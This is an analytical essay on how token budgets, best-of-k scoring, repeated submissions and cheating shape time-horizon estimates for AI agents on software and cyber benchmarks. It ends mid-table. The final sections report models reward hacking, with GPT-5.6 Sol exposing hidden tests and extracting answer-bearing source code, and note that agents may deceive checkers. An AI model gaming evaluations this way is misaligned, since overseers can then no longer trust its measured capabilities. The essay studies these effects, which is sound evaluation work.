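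The SWE-Bench Pro curves were nearly flat. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were the only OpenAI models above the plateau threshold both with and without feedback, and their curves seemed likely to level off shortly after the cap. Opus 4.5 was above the threshold only without feedback, and Opus 4.6 only with it. These mixed results probably reflect a handful of runs, since two late successes in 500 are enough to cross the threshold.

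McFadyen and colleagues give no human times for their software tasks, so we can only roughly estimate what these gains would mean for a time horizon. If a suite's tasks were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between one minute and 30 hours, each extra percentage point of average success would lengthen the 50% horizon by about 8%. A gain of 0.3 points would add 2% to the horizon, 1.3 points would add 10%, and nine points would double it.

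### Why AISI also reports a gain of 25%

In its July 2026 blog post, AISI says that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. The smaller gains of 0.3 and 1.3 points don't contradict this, because they start from the top of the typical range for both benchmarks, whereas 1 million tokens is near the bottom.

The 25% is also probably a relative increase, although AISI doesn't specify. AISI gives a figure of about 22% for maths and academic questions. In the study itself, FrontierMath scores rose from about 51% to 62.5% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, a gain of 11.7 percentage points but a relative increase of 23%. Average success on the two software benchmarks ended at about 66%, so a relative increase of 25% would mean it started at about 53% and gained 13 points. On the imaginary suite above, a 13-point gain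 would make the horizon more than two and a half times as long.

An evaluator would have missed a great deal by stopping at 1 million tokens, but almost nothing by stopping at 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. TerminalBench falls in between. The top of its typical range, 7.3 million tokens, is a generous baseline because it corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, which only the longest tasks get. The median limit is 15 minutes, and the estimate for a ten-minute limit is 0.9 million tokens, so a standard evaluation of most tasks is probably much closer to 1 million tokens than to 7.3 million. Anthropic's published result for Claude Mythos Preview used a limit of 1 million tokens per task, according to McFadyen and colleagues' list of evaluation set-ups.

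How the runs ended helps explain why the two benchmarks differ. When models received feedback, about 39% of failed TerminalBench runs had used up their tokens, compared with only about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Nearly all the other SWE-Bench Pro failures ended under the rule against repeated answers, even though the agents had been told those answers were wrong and invited to try a substantially different approach. They seem to have run out of new approaches long before using up their tokens. A larger budget would therefore have made little difference with this scaffold, though a different scaffold might have led the same model to try more approaches.

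### Rebuilding whole programs

Much longer tasks give the strongest reason to doubt that software horizons have reached a plateau. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR, an agent has to write a working copy of an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include command-line utilities, interpreters and biology tools. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, dates the benchmark's first announcement to April 2026, two months after METR's check of Opus 4.5.

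Epoch AI's original MirrorCode study allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt for all but the largest programs, 125 times what METR gave Opus 4.5. Epoch's public leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days. A single attempt at one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days, while many other software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task.

Some of these long runs succeed, or come very close. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that this would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best copies passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI considers near-perfect, although the benchmark requires a perfect score.

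Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Even with an enormous token budget, no model solved any task in the group of largest programs, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates would take an engineer weeks to months.

MirrorCode's published results also don't show exactly how much the extra tokens contributed, because the solve rates are only for the full budget. Measuring their contribution would require the same model's success rate at several budgets, such as 8 million, 32 million and 1 billion tokens. However, McFadyen and colleagues cite MirrorCode's preliminary results as a case where extra tokens helped a lot, and the model that AISI says used up to a billion tokens made progress that earlier models could not.

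Memorization is another possible explanation for the successes. The programs are mostly open source, and models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorization didn't dominate the results but can't rule out that it contributed.

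### Length, checking and model generation

The length of the tasks accounts for much of the difference between METR's suite and MirrorCode. The estimate of human time for gotree is two to 17 weeks of work, or about 80 to 680 hours. If a one-hour task takes 1 million tokens, AISI's power law implies that gotree would need between 20 million and 680 million, depending on the exponent and the estimate of human time. A budget of 8 million would end nearly every such attempt before it was finished, and 32 million would probably end most of them. For an eight-hour task, the same calculation gives only 4 to 8 million. METR's budgets can therefore be large enough for most of its own suite but far too small for MirrorCode.

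An agent also needs a way to use its tokens to make progress. AISI expects larger budgets to help most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, and MirrorCode makes this unusually easy. According to Epoch AI, the agent can run the original program on any input and compare the output with that of its own copy. There is also a scoring tool that tests the copy against the visible test cases, and the agent can run it any number of times without ending the run. Epoch AI holds back about a third of the tests to prevent agents from just storing the expected answers.

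This kind of feedback shows the agent how far it has come and what is still wrong. The Decoder reports that even when models fail to rebuild a program completely, they typically pass at least 90% of the tests. Each remaining failure is a specific fault to work on. Being told only that an answer is wrong is much less useful. In AISI's study, telling models whether their submissions were right raised overall success on SWE-Bench Pro, but increasing the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points with or without that information. Much software work has no finished program to compare against, so MirrorCode probably overstates how well agents would use a billion tokens on ordinary projects of the same length.

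On software tasks, the evidence is mixed on whether newer models benefit more from larger token budgets. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30% of MirrorCode, compared with 56% for Opus 4.7. AISI also reports that, across its benchmarks, newer models gain more from extra compute. But on TerminalBench, even Opus 4, the oldest of the six models tested, was still improving at 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, newer models were only slightly better than older ones at unlocking tasks, the smallest generational gain among the six benchmarks for which McFadyen and colleagues analysed this. A newer model seems to need a larger budget mainly when a benchmark has long tasks that earlier models couldn't complete but it can. If a benchmark has few such tasks, its curve can stay flat from one generation to the next.

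### Models released since February 2026

METR's reassuring checks cover GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. AISI's software tests also cover Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and only one later model, GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 results are only partly reassuring, because its TerminalBench curve was still rising at the cap. MirrorCode covers later models such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but it assumes that they need very large budgets.

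No one appears to have published a rerun of METR's horizon measurements at a larger budget for any model released after February 2026. METR usually checks whether a model had enough tokens, so it may have done this work without publishing it. But the result for Opus 4.5 can't be assumed to apply to these newer models. At Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours 20 minutes, the power law predicts that a run typically needs about 3 to 5 million tokens, which fits within the budget of 8 million. At 16 hours it predicts 7 to 16 million, so the same budget would stop about half of the runs or more. METR would have to raise its limits as horizons grow to keep the effect of the budget constant.

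For the newest models, other uncertainties may be larger than the effect of token budgets. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Even a budget increase that doubled the lower estimate would change it much less than this scoring choice.

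Repeating the Opus 4.5 check on version 1.1 of METR's suite might not be very informative either. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, someone who appears to work at METR accepts that the horizon of Opus 4.6 is already beyond what that suite can measure accurately. If a model fails only a few tasks, a larger budget can add only a few successes, so the horizon could seem stable even if the larger budget would help the model much more on longer tasks. A convincing check needs more long tasks. The same commenter mentions MirrorCode as one attempt to supply them, but says that its tasks turned out to be less representative of those already in the suite.

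## Larger token budgets on cyber tasks

Larger token budgets have made a much bigger difference on cybersecurity tasks than METR found on software tasks. Most of the measurements come from AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent looks for a weakness in a target system and uses it to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. The agent can usually test whether an attempt worked, so it gets some of the feedback that makes large budgets useful on MirrorCode.

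### Runs of 50 million tokens

In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described an experiment that AISI ran alongside Irregular, an AI security company. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both compacted the record of long runs.

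Evaluators previously had little reason to pay for runs this long. Earlier models often lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly led to more failed work. In this experiment the older models did improve with larger budgets, but the newer ones improved more. AISI concluded that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of its tasks had no successful run until the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a suite of 71 tasks, an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded about six of these as too hard for every model.

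Success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the budget by about the same factor. If the pattern continued, repeating the gain from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would take a budget of 1 billion.

The scaffold may account for some of the improvement, since a run of 50 million tokens depends on good compaction. AISI couldn't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. But it used the same type of scaffold for older and newer models, so the difference between them probably comes from the models.

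The June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues uses AISI's results for ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens by the study's plateau test, but two late successes are enough to count as still improving. The slope of each model's curve is more informative. It measures how much the model gains from each tenfold increase in tokens once it has begun to solve tasks. Newer models generally had steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between release date and slope. A correlation of 1 would mean that every model had a steeper slope than all the models before it. On SWE-Bench Pro the correlation was only 0.20.

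McFadyen and colleagues also estimated that, on a cyber task of average difficulty, the newest model's chance of solving the task in at least two of its five runs was 49 percentage points higher than the oldest model's. On SWE-Bench Pro, the increase was about four points. Newer models also generated about a quarter as many tokens to solve a task. They therefore need a smaller budget for any given task, but they can also solve harder tasks that require a larger one. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

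In all of these cyber runs, the agent learned whether it had succeeded. Nobody ran the same tasks without that feedback, so the results don't show how much an agent would gain from 50 million tokens if it had to decide for itself when to stop.

### Attacks on whole networks

AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. The Last Ones is a 20-hour range with 32 steps. No model AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

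*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, without a plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

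McFadyen and colleagues found plateaus on The Last Ones for two of five models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, stopped improving, probably because it couldn't complete any more steps. Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off after completing most of the steps on average. The other three were still improving at 100 million tokens.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the newer of two versions of Mythos Preview completed the cyber range The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the second range, in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates time horizons only from its narrower tasks because two ranges are too few.

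### Horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens

In July 2026, AISI published estimates of how the token budget changes the 80% horizon on those narrower tasks. For one unnamed recent model, the horizon rose from around 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to around four hours at 50 million. For what AISI calls the current frontier, it rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours. The trend across models released over the past year was also steeper at the larger budget.

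These increases can be expressed as an elasticity, which measures how strongly the horizon responds to the budget:

e = ln(h₂/h₁) / ln(B₂/B₁)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the horizons at budgets B₁ and B₂. The frontier horizon rose sevenfold when the budget rose twentyfold, so e = ln 7 / ln 20, or about 0.65. The unnamed model's horizon rose sixfold for the same budget increase, so its e is about 0.60. With an elasticity of 0.60, doubling the budget lengthens the horizon by about 52%.

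An elasticity of 0 would mean that the budget made no difference. The elasticity would be 1 if tokens were an agent's only limit and the number it needed rose in proportion to the time humans take. AISI's figures are closer to 1 than to 0, so a lack of tokens would explain a large part of the failures at 2.5 million tokens.

The elasticity estimate isn't precise to two decimal places. If "around 40 minutes" means 35 to 45 minutes and "around four hours" means 3.5 to 4.5 hours, the elasticity could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.68. This range accounts only for rounding, not for the uncertainty in the fitted horizons, which is probably larger.

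At the same elasticity, METR's rerun of Opus 4.5 with four times the budget would have multiplied the horizon by 2.3 instead of barely changing it. The difference could come from the type of task or from the smaller budget in each comparison, which was 8 million tokens for METR and 2.5 million for AISI. Much of AISI's increase may have happened below 8 million tokens, but horizons at only two budgets can't show whether it did. They also give no basis for applying the same elasticity to budgets above 50 million tokens.

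### A 14-hour horizon from a 12-hour suite

As of AISI's May post, the longest task in its suite was 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation from a fitted curve that is still above 80% at 12 hours and would fall to 80% at 14 hours if it kept the same shape.

The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope of the logistic curve, β. If an agent succeeds on 90% of four-hour tasks, its 80% horizon is nine hours with β = 1 and about 20 hours with a flatter curve of β = 0.5. The two curves predict success rates of 75% and 84% on 12-hour tasks, so only results on long tasks could distinguish them. AISI had six tasks of eight hours or more. With five runs on each, the curves' predictions would differ by fewer than three successes out of 30.

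The human times for these tasks are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its suite and used expert estimates for the rest, and it has only a few timed attempts for the six longest tasks. If every time were too long by the same proportion, both horizons would be too long by that proportion and the elasticity wouldn't change. But if only the longest tasks' times were too long, the horizon at 50 million tokens would be too long, the one at 2.5 million would hardly change, and the elasticity would be too high.

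In May, AISI wrote that without the 2.5 million token cap, success rates were so high that horizons became "impossible to calculate". As on METR's suite, when an agent passes almost every task, there are too few failures to locate the curve, and an ordinary logistic fit can give a horizon that approaches infinity.

The July estimates use a penalised fit, which counts extreme parameter values against a curve and so always gives a finite horizon. This is a standard and reasonable remedy, but when the results hardly limit the horizon, the estimate depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, which AISI doesn't give. The 14-hour figure is best read as "longer than this suite can measure". The 40-minute and four-hour estimates are well within the range of the tasks and are much better evidence.

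### The problem with a two-hour frontier

The two-hour figure is hard to reconcile with AISI's report in May that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in every run, even with only 2.5 million tokens. An agent with an 80% horizon of two hours should fail many of these tasks. With β = 1, it would succeed on only half of the eight-hour tasks and 40% of the 12-hour ones.

Adding token limits to the calculation makes the conflict worse. In the model from the earlier invented example, an agent that needs a median of 0.5 million tokens per human hour and has an 80% horizon of 16 hours without a cap would have horizons of two and 14 hours at AISI's two budgets. With 2.5 million tokens, that agent would succeed on about 28% of eight-hour tasks and 16% of 12-hour tasks, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded on 100%.

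The most likely explanation is that the two-hour figure doesn't describe Mythos Preview alone. AISI gives it for "the current frontier" and refers to a chart of the trend across models. A trend line passes below a model that is far ahead of the others, as Mythos Preview was. A May chart reproduced in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 well above both of AISI's earlier trend lines, with very wide uncertainty.

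Failures on shorter tasks could also keep the estimate low. In AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks with up to 50 million tokens, so some tasks that aren't the longest in the suite are still hard for it. A logistic curve can't represent an agent that fails some two-hour tasks and passes every 12-hour one. The curve has to fall with task length or stay nearly flat, and a penalty may then strongly affect where it crosses 80%.

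A third possibility is that the estimates come from different kinds of runs. The July figures use token censoring. If the May results came from runs with a real cap that the agents knew about, the agents may have worked faster. AISI doesn't provide enough detail to choose between these explanations.

For Mythos Preview itself, a larger budget can't add any successes on the six longest tasks. If its horizon increases at 50 million tokens, it must be passing more of the shorter tasks, which raises the fitted curve and moves the 80% crossing to the right. That would be evidence that the model can do more with a larger budget, but not that the extra tokens let it complete longer tasks, which is how most readers would understand a longer time horizon.

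The six tasks also show that a generous token budget for one task could be far too small for another of similar length. Mythos Preview solved tasks of eight to 12 hours with at most 2.5 million tokens, or no more than about 0.3 million per human hour. The Last Ones needed a budget of at least 1.5 million tokens per human hour. It has many different steps that the agent must complete in sequence, whereas the narrower tasks test one skill at a time.

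### Why AISI keeps the low cap

AISI gives two reasons for measuring its trend at 2.5 million tokens. The first is to keep results comparable across models. Its charts of easier tasks go back to GPT-3.5 Turbo, from November 2022, and every model in them had a budget of up to 2.5 million tokens. If AISI raised the budget only for new models, some of the apparent progress would come from the extra tokens.

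The other reason for the cap is to keep the suite useful for longer. A model that would otherwise pass nearly every task fails some of them under the cap, so AISI can still fit a curve to the results. AISI describes this as artificially lowering success rates, and its simple scaffold has the same effect.

A token cap can make a model look unreliable at a task when it only needs more tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded in every run on five of the six longest tasks, but not in every run on the sixth. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth task on every attempt.

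If a new model can do exactly the same tasks as its predecessor with half as many tokens, its capped horizon also goes up. That is a real improvement for anyone paying for the tokens, but a horizon measured at one budget can't distinguish it from the ability to do tasks that were previously impossible.

For safety decisions, the main danger is that a low score will look reassuring. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold for concern. An attacker who can pay for 50 million tokens has no reason to stop at 2.5 million. AISI's runs at the larger limit cost about $10 each on average, which many attackers could afford.

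AISI allows agents up to 50 million tokens on its practitioner-level and expert-level tasks and up to 100 million on the ranges. These larger budgets give a better idea of what a model can do. The 2.5 million token horizon is useful for comparing models under fixed conditions, but quoting it as a model's capability is misleading.

The cap is also becoming less effective at preventing saturation. Mythos Preview passes all the longest tasks even with the cap, and AISI could keep measuring only by lowering it further or adding harder tasks. AISI says it is developing tougher evaluations, including new ranges and active defences. Longer tasks would also allow horizons to be measured at 50 million tokens with less reliance on the penalty.

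### Evidence from outside AISI

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published a study of time horizons on cyber tasks in 2026. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, the study has 291 tasks, with human times calibrated by ten offensive security professionals, and covers models from GPT-2 to those of early 2026. The 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

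Lyptus tested a larger budget on at least one model, GPT-5.3 Codex. Raising the budget from the 2 million tokens per task used in the main results to 10 million increased the model's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These figures imply that the elasticity of the horizon with respect to the token budget is about 0.76.

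| Measurement | Budgets | Horizons | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, one recent model, 80% | 2.5 and 50 million | 40 minutes and 4 hours | 0.60 |
| AISI, frontier, 80% | 2.5 and 50 million | 2 and 14 hours | 0.65 |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex, 50% | 2 and 10 million | 3.1 and 10.5 hours | 0.76 |

A higher elasticity at 50% is expected, since a cap shortens the 50% horizon more than the 80% one. But the Lyptus figure may reflect more than the larger budget. The Decoder doesn't specify whether Lyptus reran every task with 10 million tokens or only those the agent had failed with 2 million. Rerunning only the failures would save money, but it would give the agent a second attempt at those tasks while keeping all its earlier successes.

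A second attempt can lengthen the horizon considerably, even with no increase in the budget. If success follows a logistic curve with β = 1 and a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours, and the two attempts at each task are independent, then at least one attempt succeeds half the time on tasks of about 7.5 hours. The effect would be smaller in practice, because an agent that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again. Even if the second attempt accounted for the full increase to 7.5 hours, a further increase of 40% would remain to be explained, which would lower the elasticity to about 0.21. The Lyptus result therefore supports AISI's on the direction of the effect but not necessarily on its size.

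In another independent check, *Beyond Success Rate* found that success in its replayed runs on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, rose with the number of tokens, though much more for some models than for others. On BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive work in a security operations centre, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with relatively few tokens, and runs that used more didn't reliably do better. A larger budget on Cybench typically gave the agent more time to explore and more chances to recover from a failed attempt, but continuing helped less on the defensive tasks. AISI's elasticities may therefore not apply even to all cybersecurity work.

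## Attempts, submissions and which runs count

Extra attempts can lengthen a horizon, as they may have done in the Lyptus study, depending on how the evaluator scores them. Averaging several runs of each task makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't raise it. Crediting the agent with its best run raises it, as does accepting several submissions within one run.

### Averaging over runs

METR now runs each task six times, down from eight. Averaging several runs reduces noise. If an agent has an even chance of solving a task, a single run gives a measured success rate of either 0 or 100%, while the average of six runs will typically be within about 20 percentage points of the true 50%. Each run starts afresh, so the sixth is no more likely to succeed than the first.

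Extra runs per task soon stop adding much precision. Suppose an evaluator draws 30 tasks from a large pool in which the agent always solves a third, never solves a third, and solves the rest half the time. With one run per task, the measured success rate typically misses the pool's true rate by about 9 percentage points. Six runs reduce this error to 7.8 points, eight to 7.7, and an unlimited number to 7.5. The remaining error comes from which tasks were drawn, so METR probably lost little precision by going from eight runs to six.

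METR uses human attempts to measure how long a task is, and counts only the successful ones. It can't leave out an agent's failures in the same way, because it uses the agent's runs to measure how often the agent succeeds, and every success rate would then be 100%. When Kwa and colleagues scored people the same way as agents, the human 50% horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low, because the payment scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to another task.

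### Crediting the best of several runs

Under best-of-k scoring, a task counts as solved if at least one of k independent runs succeeds. Researchers call the probability of this pass@k. If each run succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is the same for every task of a given length and follows the logistic curve with β = 1, the new 50% horizon is h/(2^(1/k) − 1), the length at which (1 − p)^k = 1/2. The table shows how much longer the horizons become.

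| Runs (k) | Single-run success at the new 50% horizon | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | unchanged | unchanged |
| 2 | 29% | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 4 | 16% | 5.3 times | 8.1 times |
| 8 | 8% | 11 times | 18 times |

A flatter curve would make the gains larger still. With β = 0.8, eight runs would make the 50% horizon 20 times as long.

These multiples are far too high for a real agent, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for it. GPT-5, for example, always passed about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it has a 50% chance of passing each mixed task on any run, a single run solves 1/3 + 1/6, or 50%, of all the tasks. Two runs solve 1/3 + 1/3 × 3/4, or 58%, whereas the formula with p = 50% gives 75%. Eight runs solve 66.5%, whereas the formula gives 99.6%. More runs can't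 raise the share above about 67%, because the agent always fails a third of the tasks.

If the success curve keeps its slope, with β = 1, a success rate of 58% at the old horizon makes the new horizon 1.4 times as long. Even unlimited runs would only double it. This is a rough estimate, because an agent that can solve a task may fail every run by chance. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing all eight runs, so it might solve some of the "never" tasks if given a very large number of attempts.

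This also changes the interpretation of the Lyptus result, in which GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. If a second attempt multiplied the horizon by 1.4, rather than the 2.4 that independent attempts would imply, it would raise the horizon to only 4.3 hours. Attributing the rest of the increase to the token budget would give an elasticity of about 0.55 instead of 0.21. GPT-5's pattern on software tasks may not hold for a different model on cyber tasks, but attempts are very unlikely to be fully independent there either.

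An evaluator can avoid the error by calculating pass@k for each task and then averaging over tasks. McFadyen and colleagues do this with a standard estimator, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where n is the number of runs on a task, c is the number that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With three successes in ten runs, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain no success, so pass@2 is 53%. METR could calculate a best-of-k horizon this way from its existing runs.

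Best-of-k scoring counts a task as solved if any of the k runs succeeds, even by luck. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each run will solve it at least once in five runs 41% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues required at least two successes in five runs to identify the tasks a model could solve reproducibly. This agent would meet that threshold only 8% of the time.

### Several submissions in one run

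An agent can also submit an answer, reconsider, and submit another within the same run. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run. In runs without feedback, models were told only that their answer had been saved, whether it was right or wrong.

The table compares success on the first submission with success after all submissions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level academic questions, which the models had to answer without tools.

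| Benchmark | Average gain | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 10.4 points | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 points | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 points | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |

On the two software benchmarks, these gains are much larger than the 1.3 and 0.3 points from raising the token budget beyond its typical range. On the imaginary suite used earlier to convert points into horizons, the gains would make the 50% horizon 2.2 and 2.9 times as long. Agents that test their work thoroughly before their first submission would gain less.

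Most of the improvement on SWE-Bench Pro didn't depend on feedback. After each submission, the model was prompted to consider whether its approach was likely to be correct, and to refine it or try another. This alone added 12.7 points, nearly all of them within four submissions. Models also tended to keep a correct answer once they found one, so counting only the last submission would give about the same result, and any user could get this gain by asking the agent to reconsider its answer.

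Feedback made a clear additional difference on SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, the four-point difference between runs with and without feedback is probably partly luck. McFadyen and colleagues found no significant effect of feedback on whether TerminalBench runs eventually succeeded when they compared runs statistically within tasks. Their figures also imply that about 54% of first submissions were correct in the runs with feedback and about 56% in the runs without. No model had received feedback at that point, so the gap is probably due to chance, and the lower starting point makes the gain with feedback look larger.

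On TerminalBench, models reached 90% of the total gain within five submissions when they had feedback, compared with 14 when they didn't. Without feedback that it has succeeded, a model may keep changing a solution that already works.

On Humanity's Last Exam, feedback nearly tripled the gain. Models made many short guesses and kept improving for 12 or 13 submissions. The study left out multiple-choice questions, where an agent could have tried each option in turn.

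Newer models tended to gain less from repeated submissions on TerminalBench and Humanity's Last Exam, probably because they solved more tasks the first time. There was no trend on SWE-Bench Pro. All of these patterns are tentative because they come from only six models.

Published results often omit these choices. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 28 didn't state how many submissions a run allowed, and 34 didn't state how many runs there were per task. When a source gives a submission limit, it is generally one. For the same model and token budget, the score from a single-submission evaluation could differ by more than ten points from the score under AISI's protocol.

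### One deep run or ten shallow ones

Best-of-k usually uses k times as many tokens as a single run, so part of its advantage may come from the extra compute. To control for this, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One run | Ten runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
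| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | +6.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | +2.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | +18.9 points |

Splitting the tokens across several runs helps only if each run still gets enough to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs were already better than one at a total of about 219,000 tokens, or 22,000 each. On TerminalBench, ten runs became better only at a total somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens, and on SWE-Bench Pro between 23 and 30 million. Below those totals, a single long run solved more of the software tasks.

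The shallow runs are token-censored long runs, not new runs with small budgets, so the comparison may understate the benefit of splitting.

Newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several runs on all five benchmarks. The trend was strongest on TerminalBench, where the rank correlation between release date and gain was −0.73. Opus 4.6 solved fewer TerminalBench tasks with ten shallow runs than with one deep run. Newer models may gain less because they are better at using a long run to recover from their own mistakes, so they have less need to start again.

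These are averages over whole benchmarks, but a time horizon depends on how the gain varies with task length. The invented agent from the earlier example has an uncapped horizon of four hours and needs a median of 1 million tokens per human hour. Suppose it gets 8 million tokens per task and, generously, that its runs are fully independent.

| Human time | One run of 8 million | Ten runs of 0.8 million |
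|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 78% | 98% |
| 2 hours | 61% | 72% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 24% |
| 8 hours | 17% | 3% |

Splitting the tokens across ten runs helps on short tasks but hurts on long ones. The 50% horizon falls slightly, from 2.8 to 2.7 hours, while the 80% horizon rises from 0.9 to 1.8 hours. The ten runs would do worse if the agent's failures were concentrated on the same tasks, as GPT-5's were. An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens who wants to measure the longest tasks an agent can complete should therefore favour fewer runs with more tokens each.

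*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) set budgets in hours instead of tokens. It gave agents and human experts the same total time on machine-learning research problems, which could be spread over several attempts. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Restarting is an easy way to find a good quick solution, but separate attempts can't build on each other. The smaller gains from splitting in AISI's newer models suggest that agents have become better at sustained work since 2024.

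### When a user can pick the best run

Best-of-k fairly measures what an agent can do for a user if the user can tell which of the k results is right, but not otherwise. McFadyen and colleagues similarly consider feedback most realistic where a program, a formal proof or a tool's output can confirm an answer.

The seven RE-Bench problems include both situations. In one, the agent writes a faster program for a calculation on a graphics processor. A user can time ten versions and keep the fastest, so best-of-ten is fair. In another, the agent predicts the best settings for a large training run, using only experiments with less than a fiftieth of its compute. To compare ten predictions, the user would have to do the large training runs that the predictions were meant to avoid.

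Checking solutions by hand can also take more time than it saves. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on METR's own programming issues, the code's maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to score a solution. At that rate, scoring eight solutions would take 28 minutes, but the maintainers fixed five of the six issues themselves in 20 minutes or less. On longer tasks, review would be a smaller share of the work, so best-of-k would make more sense.

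In a cyberattack, the attacker can often see whether an exploit has worked, so best-of-k is close to a fair measure of risk, although failed attempts on a live network may alert the defenders. But someone who asks an expert-level question like those in Humanity's Last Exam usually can't tell which of ten answers is correct, so most of the 18.9-point gain from ten runs on that benchmark is unavailable in practice. A second model may be able to choose for the user. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a language model that selected the best answer recovered much of the gain from repeated runs on some benchmarks.

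A checker's mistakes accumulate over attempts. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers, ten wrong answers have a 40% chance of producing at least one false success. In a check against two stronger models, the language model that graded Humanity's Last Exam had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers. That error rate could add at most about half a percentage point over ten runs.

Agents can also deliberately deceive a checker, and best-of-k scoring then counts the deceptive run as a success. If an agent cheats in 10% of its runs, a set of eight runs has a 57% chance of including at least one that cheats.

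### Runs in which the agent cheats

In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues noticed that models sometimes cheated on one RE-Bench problem by getting around a ban on certain functions. Automatic checks couldn't detect how they did this, but Kwa and colleagues found no meaningful effect on their time horizon results. By June 2026, cheating could change a time horizon estimate by a factor of more than 20.

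That month, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on version 1.1 of the suite. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. It counts reward hacking and any strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code designed to reveal a task's hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

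| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
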